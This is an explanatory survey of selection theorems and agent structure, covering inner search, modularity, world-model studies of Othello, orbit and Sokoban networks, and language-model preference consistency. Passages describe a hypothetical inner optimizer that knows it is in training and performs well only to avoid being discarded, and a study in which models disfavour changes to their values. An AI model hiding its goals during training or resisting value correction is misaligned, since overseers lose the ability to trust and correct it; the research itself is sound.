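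A lookup table needs a row for every possible history. If each step brings one of two observations, the table needs about two million rows for twenty steps and more than two quintillion for sixty. A limit on description length therefore excludes tables as runs get longer. The limit must still be long enough to describe an actual agent, or no good policy would be left.

Altair hopes for a function that takes the policy's size, the running time and the shortfall in performance, and returns the least agent structure the policy can have. He uses "agent structure" to mean roughly a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. A developer would know all three inputs for a trained network, so such a function would be very useful.

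The agent structure theorem may not exist. Altair says that he doesn't yet have even a conjecture, because he has described what kind of object each term is, including the degree of agent structure, but hasn't defined the terms. A whole family of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure. The length limit doesn't exclude wall-followers, since they are shorter than planners. The class of environments has to be diverse enough to defeat every simple rule to exclude them, and nobody knows how diverse that is. The setting is also dualistic, which Altair accepts in order to make progress.

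*Agent structure problem* argues that a disproof would also be good news, because systems could then be reliably capable in many environments without being agents, which would make them less dangerous. In the meantime, two results from Altair's research group, Dovetail, have made parts of the problem precise.

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross measures a policy's structure by its robustness, meaning how fast its performance grows as the environment gets bigger, rather than by performance alone. Cross argues that every finite environment has a finite lookup table that comes arbitrarily close to the optimal strategy, so no performance threshold can require structure. As the environment grows, however, any such table eventually runs out of entries.

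The policies in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* are deterministic finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as observations come in. One with ten states must return to an earlier state within ten steps, so if it keeps doing well in ever larger environments, it must reuse its states in some helpful way. A table that only works through a list of histories lacks this kind of structure. But the wall-follower also has it, since it needs only a few states to work in loopless mazes of any size.

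*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves the other result, which measures information. If an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal for a given reward gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. The proof uses symmetry: swapping the effects of different actions can turn any environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments.

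With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, the same as the length of a bare table that lists one action for each state. So every bit of the table is about the environment, and the table satisfies the theorem without any search. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form a world model must take.

No theorem here proves that a system that performs well must contain an inner search. The closest ones prove that an automaton has loops or that a policy contains information, and systems far simpler than a planner have both.

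### Could a small enough system be safe?

Limiting description length makes inner optimizers harder to avoid, because a search is a compact way to perform well. A program that reads a map and finds a path is much shorter than a list of a trillion routes. The limit also doesn't penalize long searches, since a short program can run for a very long time.

Circuit size is a stricter measure, because a circuit has separate gates for each operation, so a longer search makes it larger. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain an inner optimizer with bad aims. There is a simple argument that it couldn't. Suppose part of the circuit optimizes for a different goal, and solves the task only because it has calculated that doing so serves that goal. This calculation takes gates. A circuit that solved the task without it would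 be smaller, so the first circuit wasn't the smallest.

The weak step is the assumption that one can remove the scheming and keep the useful work. If the same gates do both, as in an agent like Flint's, there may be no gates that can be removed. Hubinger argued in 2019 that the answer also depends on the task. Some tasks may be so varied that even the smallest circuit has to learn a policy while it runs. Like today's developers, the circuit would then keep whatever policy performs well, and that policy may be misaligned for the same reasons.

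Hubinger's argument is informal and relies on the assumption that a search for good policies tends to find misaligned ones. It gives a reason to doubt that minimal size guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that minimal circuits are usually dangerous. Gradient descent also has no particular tendency to find the smallest possible circuit, so whether minimal circuits are safe is only indirectly relevant to real training.

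### Does selection produce separate modules?

If the search were a separate module, people could look for it and read the goal it takes as input. Wentworth therefore hopes to prove first that selection produces modules at all. Biology has many examples of modularity. Changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, and biologists can make bacteria follow different chemicals by swapping their receptor circuits.

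In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to produce modular logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. A second goal replaced the "and" with "or". Circuits selected for a single fixed goal were usually not modular. When the goal kept switching between the two, the circuits developed one part for each pair of inputs and another part to combine the answers, so they could adapt to each change of goal with only a little rewiring.

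The result fits the idea that varied environments shape internal structure, but the two goals shared sub-problems. Wentworth expects shared sub-problems to be common in nature, where the environment consists of fairly separate things, though he knew of no general theorem for the effect. The result also doesn't show selection producing an optimizer, because a modular circuit that compares four inputs doesn't contain one.

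Nayebi does have a theorem under the name "informational modularity". It takes the memory theorem, which limits how often a capable agent can confuse two histories that call for opposite confident bets, and applies it to separate blocks of tasks. Suppose a robot bets on doors in one block and on the weather in the other. If block i makes up a share p of the tests and the relevant bets have a margin of at least γ, the proportion of cases in which the robot's memory confuses such histories within that block is at most

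2 × (average regret) × (1 + 2γ) / (4γp).

With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 1 percent, this bound is 6 percent for a block with half the tests. It rises to 60 percent for a block with a twentieth of them, which is too high to constrain much.

The larger problem is that the theorem concerns what the memory distinguishes, not how it is laid out. Suppose the robot has to remember whether a door is locked and whether rain is likely. It could store the two facts separately, or it could store one of four arbitrary symbols, one for each combination, so that no part of its memory represents the door alone. Both layouts satisfy the theorem. Nayebi's discussion lists "modular decomposition" among the consequences of task demands, which is more than the corollary proves.

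### Broad optima and a doubtful sign

Wentworth's other explanation for modules relies on broad optima, which are designs that tolerate small changes to their parameters. He gives three arguments that these designs should be modular.

The first argument is based on counting parameters. Suppose a module has a hundred parameters and passes only three numbers to the rest of the system. Many changes to the parameters should then leave those three numbers the same. But the module passes on three numbers for each input, so keeping them the same for fifty inputs can impose 150 conditions, more than a hundred parameters can generally meet. A non-modular system with spare parameters would also have harmless changes, so the argument needs a comparison of modular and non-modular systems, which it lacks.

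The second argument, which Wentworth himself calls questionable, is that a mutation in a modular system usually damages only one module. The third is meant to support the second with calculus. Near an optimum with two parameters, let a and b be the curvatures, which measure how quickly performance falls when only one parameter changes, and let c be the interaction between the parameters. The matrix of second derivatives has determinant ab − c², and Wentworth takes a large determinant to mean a broad peak. Interactions lower the determinant, so he concludes that they narrow the peak.

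The sign appears to be wrong. The area in which performance falls by less than a small amount ε is

2πε / √(ab − c²),

so a *smaller* determinant means a broader peak. With both curvatures equal to 2:

| Interaction | Determinant | Area, relative to no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | 3.2 |

Interaction broadens the peak because a change in one parameter can make up for a change in the other. A reader raised this objection under the post, noting that even with one parameter, a larger second derivative means a sharper peak. Wentworth conceded that he might well have made a sign error that reversed the argument. He had been picturing broad peaks as roughly circular and narrow ones as long and thin, and wondered whether he had held the wrong quantities fixed.

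That seems to be what happened. The table fixes how much harm each parameter does when it changes *alone*. One could instead fix how far each parameter can move when the other is free to compensate, which is close to the reader's suggestion of working with the inverse matrix. An interaction of 1 then requires curvatures of about 2.41, and the area shrinks by 9 percent. Wentworth's conclusion holds in this version.

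A third measure gives no effect. If small random mutations change both parameters independently, the interaction cancels out and the average harm depends only on the curvatures. So the calculus can give any of the three answers, depending on what we hold fixed, and we would need a reason from the theory of selection to choose what to hold fixed.

Neural networks usually have directions in which the parameters can change without affecting performance, which makes the determinant zero. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such cases by measuring how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the standard rises. If the loss is x² + y², making the permitted loss a hundred times smaller makes the area of good parameters a hundred times smaller. If the loss is (x + y)², the area within any fixed range of parameters becomes only about ten times smaller, because x can rise while y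 falls by the same amount without changing the loss. For a strict enough standard, the flat direction matters more than any difference in curvature.

The second loss is the same example with curvatures of 2 and an interaction of 2, the strongest possible at those curvatures. This interaction produces the broadest optimum because the two parameters have the same effect, which doesn't look much like modularity. However, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues gave a heuristic argument in 2024 that modular networks tend to have more flat directions. If they are right, broad optima could still favour modules, but through the number of flat directions rather than the determinant.

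Charlie Steiner objected to johnswentworth that broad optima should make small mutations nearly harmless, but the genes that lay out an animal's body don't seem to work that way. A small mutation there can add an entire body segment, which is a large change but isn't automatically bad. Steiner suggested that evolution favours modules with simple interfaces because it can copy and rearrange them, which lets a species respond quickly to a new environment. This explanation fits Kashtan and Alon's simulations better than the broad-optimum argument does, because the simulated circuits also had to change function with little rewiring.

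### What would the inner search aim at?

Even a complete proof of the run-time search argument would not show what goal the search has. Selection favours systems that search at run time because their choices score well, so it constrains the goal only in situations where those choices are scored.

Suppose every exit in the robot's mazes has a green door, and only one maze in a thousand also has a green door that leads nowhere. One robot searches the map for the exit, and another searches for the nearest green door. A training set of a thousand random mazes has a 37 percent chance of containing none where the two could behave differently, in which case they get identical scores and selection on performance can't favor the first. If a few such mazes turn up, the second robot loses perhaps a tenth of a percent of its score. That difference may be too small for selection to act on, and selection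 can favor the first robot only if training also produces it.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* acknowledges the same gap in its own setting. Policies that score well on one utility function may be trying to increase a different but similar one. A proof that all the surviving policies were full agents, with a world model, a planner and values, would therefore not rule out the robot that wants green doors.

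More varied training helps with this kind of mistake because the two goals are more likely to lead to different behaviour while the system is still being scored. But the same variety also favours run-time search, and it helps much less against an inner optimizer that knows it is in training. Such a system could have almost any goal and still choose the exit every time, because escaping mazes keeps it from being discarded. Its score then reflects its understanding of the selection process and carries almost no information about its goal.

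A developer would have to look inside the system to find its goal. If Wentworth's conjecture about modules is true, they could find the search process and examine the goal it takes as input. In a tangled agent like Flint's, the goal might not be in any one place.

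## Do trained networks have the structure the theorems predict?

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for world models, plans and consistent goals, with mixed results. They have found working plans in a game-playing agent and fairly consistent preferences in language models. But one network that predicts orbits almost perfectly doesn't seem to have learned the law of gravity.

A trained network that lacks the predicted structure needn't refute a selection theorem, because the theorems cover only agents that perform well across a certain range of tasks. If the proof is sound, the network must fail at some of those tasks or fall outside the theorem's setting. The interesting question is whether training produces agents that meet the theorem's conditions.

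### What training adds

Suppose a network predicts the brightness of a lamp from the positions of two dials, x₁ and x₂. The brightness is twice the position of the first dial, and the second dial isn't connected to anything. The network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns the two weights. If the dials were always at the same position during training, any weights that sum to 2 fit the data perfectly.

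Gradient descent changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here it always changes both weights by the same amount, so the result depends on where it starts:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Training error | Prediction when only the first dial is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 0 (the true weights) | 2 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

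A theorem about every network with zero training error can't distinguish these three. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few examples where only one dial moves would.

Even with such examples, training may stop too early. Suppose the dials sometimes differ slightly, so that only the true weights are optimal. At a typical learning rate, the error in the sum of the weights might shrink by 10 percent a step and the error in their difference by only 0.01 percent. A network that starts at zero would have weights of about 1.01 and 0.99 after 100 steps. Its predictions on the training data would be excellent, but it would still weight the two dials almost equally.

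Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the same problem. Every learner has to go beyond its data, and if all functions were equally likely to be true, every way of doing so would work equally well on average. A learner can therefore do well on some functions only by doing worse on others. Its inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to learn from limited data, and this bias can differ between networks that perform equally well in training.

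### Othello boards

The board game Othello became a standard test of world models around 2023. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board, and the network's only input is a list of moves. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on such lists, checked whether its predicted moves were legal, and used probes to look for the state of the board in its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity.

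How well the probes worked depended on how researchers described the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) got different results when they looked for black and white tiles than when they swapped the colours according to whose turn it was. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which might be using something else correlated with it.

Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether networks use the board when they learn a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of labelled games, and compared its predictions for other games. A network that uses the board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board by different moves, and its predictions shouldn't always agree for games that reach different boards. The table gives scores for both requirements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is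 uninformative. The transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Unlike the transformer, the LSTM and Mamba carry forward a summary of the input so far.

| Network | Same board, same guess | Different boards, different guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, Othello-trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no Othello training | 0.44 | 0.68 |
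| LSTM, Othello-trained | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, no Othello training | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, Othello-trained | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Learning to predict moves from 20 million games didn't improve either of the transformer's scores. It made the other two networks better at recognizing the same board and worse at telling different boards apart.

The trained networks seem to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. The networks also treated different boards more alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

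This isn't a counterexample to Nayebi's memory theorem. Two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later, so an agent that must predict those later moves must keep information that distinguishes the boards. A transformer has that information because it can look back at the full list of moves at every step. That list counts as memory in Nayebi's sense, and the network can work out the legal moves from it each time without storing the board. It's also unclear whether the network meets the theorem's premise about performance, since Vafa and colleagues put the share of legal predictions at about 90 percent in one place and nearly 100 percent in another.

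The Gooder Regulator theorem does require a compact model, but only when memory is scarce. In one of Vafa and colleagues' simpler tests, a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the network has to predict legal moves. All five types of network did so perfectly. The transformer scored 0.48 for making the same guess about the same position, while the four that carry a summary forward scored between 0.57 and 0.78. This fits the idea that a memory bottleneck encourages a compact model, but the evidence is weak because the trained transformer had the highest such score of the five in Othello.

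Networks with better scores on the two requirements also more easily learned other facts about the board that their original training hadn't tested, such as which player had more tiles. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish between states if its goals don't depend on the difference, so poor results on new tasks don't contradict the theorems.

### Orbits without mechanics

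Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network trained to predict the positions of planets, as Kepler could, would learn Newton's laws, which also explain the forces involved and apply to much else. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

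They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They did the same with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the model's predictions followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different law in each of five samples, and three of the five didn't involve distance. It found the correct law every time when they used it on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

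The comparison isn't quite fair, because the comparison model was given the planets' masses, while the network had to estimate them from positions, which reveal very little about mass. A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path around the sun, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The planets' pull on each other might have revealed their masses, but the simulation left it out. In principle the sun's wobble could also reveal them, but the network received positions in steps of about 2 million kilometres, and even Jupiter moves the sun by less than that.

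Missing masses can't explain the whole failure, because the force on any one planet should still grow as it approaches the sun, and a law that omits distance can't predict this. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They mention a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. Unlike the transformer, that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

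This counts against the informal hope that a network will learn the underlying mechanics just by predicting well. It doesn't refute the world-model theorems, because the network never had to pursue varied goals or choose actions.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The orbit network plausibly has a world model by this definition, but it fails the stricter test of whether it uses Newton's variables when it learns something new.

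### How much of a model does a task require?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 predict that many agents will have only partial models. In one, Harwood and colleagues measured how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about its environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives 46 bits of information about 1,900 independent transition probabilities, or about 0.02 bits each. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task and reveal almost nothing about most of its environment. The result assumes an exactly optimal policy, which trained networks rarely have.

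The other paper, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), concerns agents that are good at many tasks but use only some of the available actions. It calls an action an affordance in a given state if the action reliably has its intended result there. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for one across the room. The paper proves that a competent agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities for its affordances, but the theorem guarantees nothing about anything else.

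The theorem also relaxes the condition that the agent must do well at *every* goal. Suppose its chance of success is within ζ of the best possible on all but a fraction δ of tasks with up to n steps. The probability that the recovered model is wrong by at least φ + ε about a given transition is then at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.055 and ρ is about 0.44. If ε = 0.05, the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than 3 percent.

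This looks closer to real training, in which a network does well on most tasks and badly on a few. But the theorem assumes that the agent's failures are independent, and a trained network's failures tend to have common causes. The lamp network with weights of 1 and 1 would be wrong every time somebody turned only one dial. An agent with one false belief about a door might fail every question about that door and still fail fewer than 5 percent of its tasks overall. Asking it more questions about the door wouldn't correct the recovered model.

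Khetarpal and colleagues' experiment tests a different claim, that partial models make planning more efficient. They asked an existing language model to predict the results of a robot's actions as it moved blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, a search that considered all actions found no reward within its budget of four imagined runs. When the language model first chose which actions were possible, the search found a reward after 2.75 runs on average. With seven blocks, the average reward in the actual simulator was 0.21 with the restriction and −0.84 without it. These averages come from only four repetitions, and with three blocks the restricted search needed slightly more language model queries (43 instead of 40). The experiment did not recover a model from a trained agent's choices, so the theorem remains untested.

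The small experiment by Richens and colleagues is still the closest to a direct test, although its agents had learned explicit models from the start.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The prediction about planning comes from an informal argument that varied tasks favour a search at run time. The puzzle game Sokoban is a good test of it. An agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid, and since it can't pull boxes, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels vary too much to memorize, and the agent can see the whole board before it moves.

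In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned this game without an explicit world model. Other researchers had already noticed that agents of this type solve more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. Complicated rules of thumb could have caused this, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves.

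Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones trained only on the board. The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also developed over time. The agent seemed to extend several at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a short route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans they read from it became better predictions of its later actions.

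The researchers changed these plans to test whether they guide the agent. They built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the agent's activations so that it would represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. As a control, they made changes of a similar size using randomly initialized probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

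| Layer of the network | Agent's own route: plan edited | Random edit | Box's route: plan edited | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked. For the agent's own route, the success rate of random edits had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes, so some must have worked quite often. This may be because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent take the other one.

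Evidence from different points in training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans were easier to read also gained more from extra thinking time.

This is good evidence that selection on performance can produce a run-time search that nobody designed, but it doesn't settle Wentworth's conjecture that such an agent must contain a separate world model and search process. The agent represents its plans square by square in all three layers, and Bush and colleagues didn't isolate a model of the game's rules that the search uses. The agent looks at least as much like Flint's tangled agent, which keeps improving a plan without storing a distinct model. Bush and colleagues deliberately use a definition of planning that doesn't require such a model, but does require the agent to form plans,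 evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

The network's design probably helped it learn to plan, since its memory has the same 8×8 layout as the board and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a differently built network and in a second game, Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. An agent that didn't would not contradict any of the theorems, because a simple rule can sometimes do the same job as a search.

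Comparable evidence about other networks is more limited. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in a chess network in 2024. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the algorithm a small transformer had learned for a symbolic reasoning task, but Bush and colleagues consider that task much simpler than planning. For large language models, Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct mistakes in its written reasoning. Like the Sokoban agent's use of thinking time, this is evidence about the model's output, and it doesn't show whether the written plan determines the answer.

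### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The coherence theorems predict that a system under enough pressure to avoid dominated strategies will act as if it had a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for one in 23 language models released by early 2025, such as GPT-4o. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, for example "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

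They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. Under this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Preference cycles, like the one in the pizza example, became rarer and made up less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. If a model tossed a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles.

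This is strong evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show immunity to money pumps. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even if only 1 percent were cyclic, a trader would have more than 200,000 cycles to exploit.

A good fit also doesn't show that the preferences are complete. In Thornley's example of a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, suppose the mean utilities are 1 for the egg, 0 for the egg minus a dollar and 0.5 for the album, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 20. The formula then predicts that the agent will choose the egg over the egg minus a dollar more than 99.9 percent of the time, but will choose between the album and either egg option almost at random. An agent with a preferential gap, the kind of incompleteness Thornley defends, might answer the same way if it had to say "A" or "B".

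Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models choose more decisively, and they describe decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. A more direct test would take pairs on which a model is evenly split, improve one option slightly, and see whether the split changes.

The larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. They valued a lottery at roughly the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, they valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election at about the weighted average of their values for individual Democratic candidates winning.

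Their choices over time fit the theory less well. Larger models increasingly discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people do. Suppose an agent values money t months away at 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at only $682. But it prefers $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $214 and $172. If it still discounts the same way two years later, it will then prefer the $1,000. A trader could therefore charge it to swap the $1,000 for the $1,500 today, and charge it again to swap back in two years. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight, but it is also a standard example of exploitable preferences. Their test for cycles wouldn't detect this because it compares preferences at a single time.

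Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does when it isn't given a list of options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. The largest models gave that answer a little over 60 percent of the time. This percentage doesn't show whether the other answers followed a pattern. A model that keeps saving the same lower-ranked painting may be consistently pursuing some other goal, whereas no goal explains the errors of a model that saves a different one each time. The first case is much closer to what people fear from an inner optimizer.

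None of these failures refutes a coherence theorem, because nothing in the study suggests that training exposed the models to traders or penalized them for dominated strategies. For the same reason, the positive results don't confirm that selection against exploitation produces utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more closely, and suspect that this comes from training on overlapping text. The models may have learned consistent preferences from what people have written, as with their answers about Newcomb's problem.

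Probes provide some evidence about internal structure too. They could predict a model's utility for an outcome from its activations, and in larger models they did so nearly as well as the fitted utilities. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and this result lacks the kind of intervention that made the Sokoban evidence persuasive.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to the claim that capable agents protect their goals. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked it to compare those futures with other outcomes. Larger models tended to rate a reversal lower the more strongly they held the original preference. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues similarly judge a change to their goals by their current goals. But the theorem about those agents applies to agents that can act to prevent the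 change, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that the models actively resist having their values altered.

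## Does asking what training yields replace asking how an agent should reason?

Larger language models increasingly discount delayed money hyperbolically, a habit that a trader can exploit. Someone could answer the predictive question of why training produced this habit, perhaps by tracing it to human writing in the training data. Even a complete answer would leave open the normative question of whether the habit is a mistake.

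Many selection theorems can be read as predictions about which agents selection will produce or as advice on how an agent should reason. The Kelly criterion predicts which bettors will end up with the money, but Wentworth says it gives no philosophical reason to bet like them. A donor might think her millionth dollar will do as much good as her first. To maximize her expected wealth, she would stake everything on every favourable bet, although she would almost certainly end up with nothing. Selection soon removes such donors from the market, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the value of a dollar.

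### Why one might drop the normative question

Developers build capable AI systems by training networks and keeping what scores well, not by writing down the rules of ideal reasoning, so a theory of ideal reasoners may not describe any system that anyone builds. Evolution also produced people through selection, and a system that is supposed to learn human values has to model people as they are.

Wentworth's favourite small example, which he described on AXRP, is the bacterium *E. coli* looking for sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It detects the difference with a sensor molecule that gains phosphate groups on contact with sugar. If the concentration stays high, the number of phosphates drifts back to its usual level, so the phosphate count tracks changes in the amount of sugar rather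 than the amount itself.

Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information, models its surroundings and makes decisions, but they model it with systems of chemical equations that contain no goals or beliefs. There is little point in asking whether the bacterium ought to reason this way. Biologists lack a way to derive its goals and world model from the chemistry, and a theorem about what evolution favours might provide one.

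Wentworth still thinks ideal agents matter. When his interviewer suggested that a very powerful AI might be more like an ideal agent than like *E. coli*, he replied that ideal agents are the limiting case that real agents approach. He expects humans to be closer to that limit than *E. coli*, and both to be much closer than a rock. He also thinks that real agents are the best source of clues about the ideal. If they don't fit the current mathematics, that is "a pretty strong hint that something is wrong with that math". He took financial markets as such a hint about the coherence theorems.

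This inference works for markets because they do well by the theorems' standard: nobody can take money from them for free. People who discount hyperbolically don't fit the theorems either, but a trader can exploit them, so most economists would find fault with the people rather than the theorems. To tell where the fault lies in a given case, Wentworth needs an independent standard of doing well. His approach therefore keeps part of the normative question, though the question is now about good performance rather than good reasoning.

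### Why Demski and Garrabrant still ask it

Demski and Garrabrant want to formalize good reasoning for embedded agents. A proof that training nearly always produces agents that take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill would establish an alarming fact about training, but it wouldn't explain how an agent that can predict its own choice should evaluate the option it doesn't choose.

Demski and Garrabrant study the embedded agency subproblems because they are worried about the basic concepts. The usual ideas of choosing, modelling and being an agent work for Alexei, who is outside his game, but not for Emmy, who is part of her world. Developers who still relied on those ideas while building powerful optimizers would be in a bad position, and Demski and Garrabrant think work on capabilities alone is unlikely to clear up the confusion. In their closing section, they say their reason is not that AI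 systems will fail unless somebody solves these problems. They aren't imagining a future system that causes a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and in most cases they don't try to connect a research problem to a particular failure.

"Embedded Agency" compares its approach to science and most other alignment research to engineering, because it starts from what is confusing rather than from what a particular system needs. It also argues that this approach has a practical advantage, since researchers who think only about usefulness are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion sooner.

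Demski and Garrabrant hope that developers will be able to analyse their systems and be confident about how they will behave, with less reliance on trial and error. The obvious objection is that developers keep building more capable systems without any of this understanding. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this is possible, since evolution did the same, but a capable system that nobody understands is not evidence against their hope.

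It is hard to say what would be evidence against a theory of good embedded reasoning. *Agent foundations*, a post about this kind of research, calls the field "not really math, not really science". It describes the classical view that a scientific theory must fit what people observe, whereas the axioms of mathematics needn't describe anything real. An agent that reasons badly doesn't refute a theory of good reasoning, and a valid proof doesn't show that the theory defined good reasoning correctly. Reading selection theorems as predictions about what training yields has an advantage here, because researchers can test the predictions by training some agents.

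Part of what Demski and Garrabrant ask is descriptive rather than normative. Discussing the two bills, they wonder "how do real-world agents nonetheless figure out to take the $10?" People do take the $10, so their brains must have some evolved way of dealing with the problem. How it works is a question about selected systems, which makes it a natural question for Wentworth's program.

### When selection favours good reasoning

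The two readings are closest for non-dominated strategies, which johnswentworth also calls Pareto optimal. Avoiding dominated strategies is hard to dispute as advice, since switching to a strategy that dominates yours can't leave you worse off. The prediction that selected agents will avoid them is also plausible, because rivals with the better strategy should do better.

Thomas Kwa's main lesson from the post was that any argument involving coherence should come down to selection. That seems right for predictions about AI systems, but too strong as a general rule. If Emmy notices that she is about to pay for a series of pizza swaps that returns her to where she started, she has a reason to refuse that would be just as good if no selection process had ever existed.

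The two readings differ when the selection process rewards something other than what the agent wants. For example, using contraception may be a dominated strategy for leaving descendants but an excellent way for someone to get what they want. The readings also differ when the process scores single actions but the agent is better off evaluating whole policies, as in Newcomb's problem.

Rare situations are another cause. A design that fails only in a situation that training happens not to include is dominated, but it scores the same as a design that succeeds there.

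Careful thought also takes time. An agent that decides in one second and wastes one decision in a hundred makes 99 good decisions every hundred seconds. An agent that takes two seconds and never makes a mistake makes 50. Selection for total output favours the careless agent, even though it sometimes picks a dominated option. Selection and the classical theorems would agree again if the theorems counted thinking time as a resource, because the slow agent would then be the dominated one. But they don't count it, and an embedded agent always uses some time to think.

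For world models, asking what training yields has largely replaced asking how an agent should reason. Many people read Savage's axioms about preferences as requirements of rationality. Richens and colleagues note that the version of their theorem about an agent's own beliefs needs much weaker assumptions than Savage's. They also say their results remove the need to assume that agents have world models, as some theories of natural agents do. Nobody has to argue that an agent *should* model its world if it can't achieve a wide range of goals without doing so.

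### Does choosing the tasks bring the norm back?

Nayebi's theorems suggest an argument that the question of how an agent should reason can't be avoided. Nayebi writes, "Necessity is task-relative," meaning that different tasks select for different internal structures. If developers want training to produce good reasoners, they have to choose tasks that select for good reasoning, and to do that, it seems they must already know what good reasoning is.

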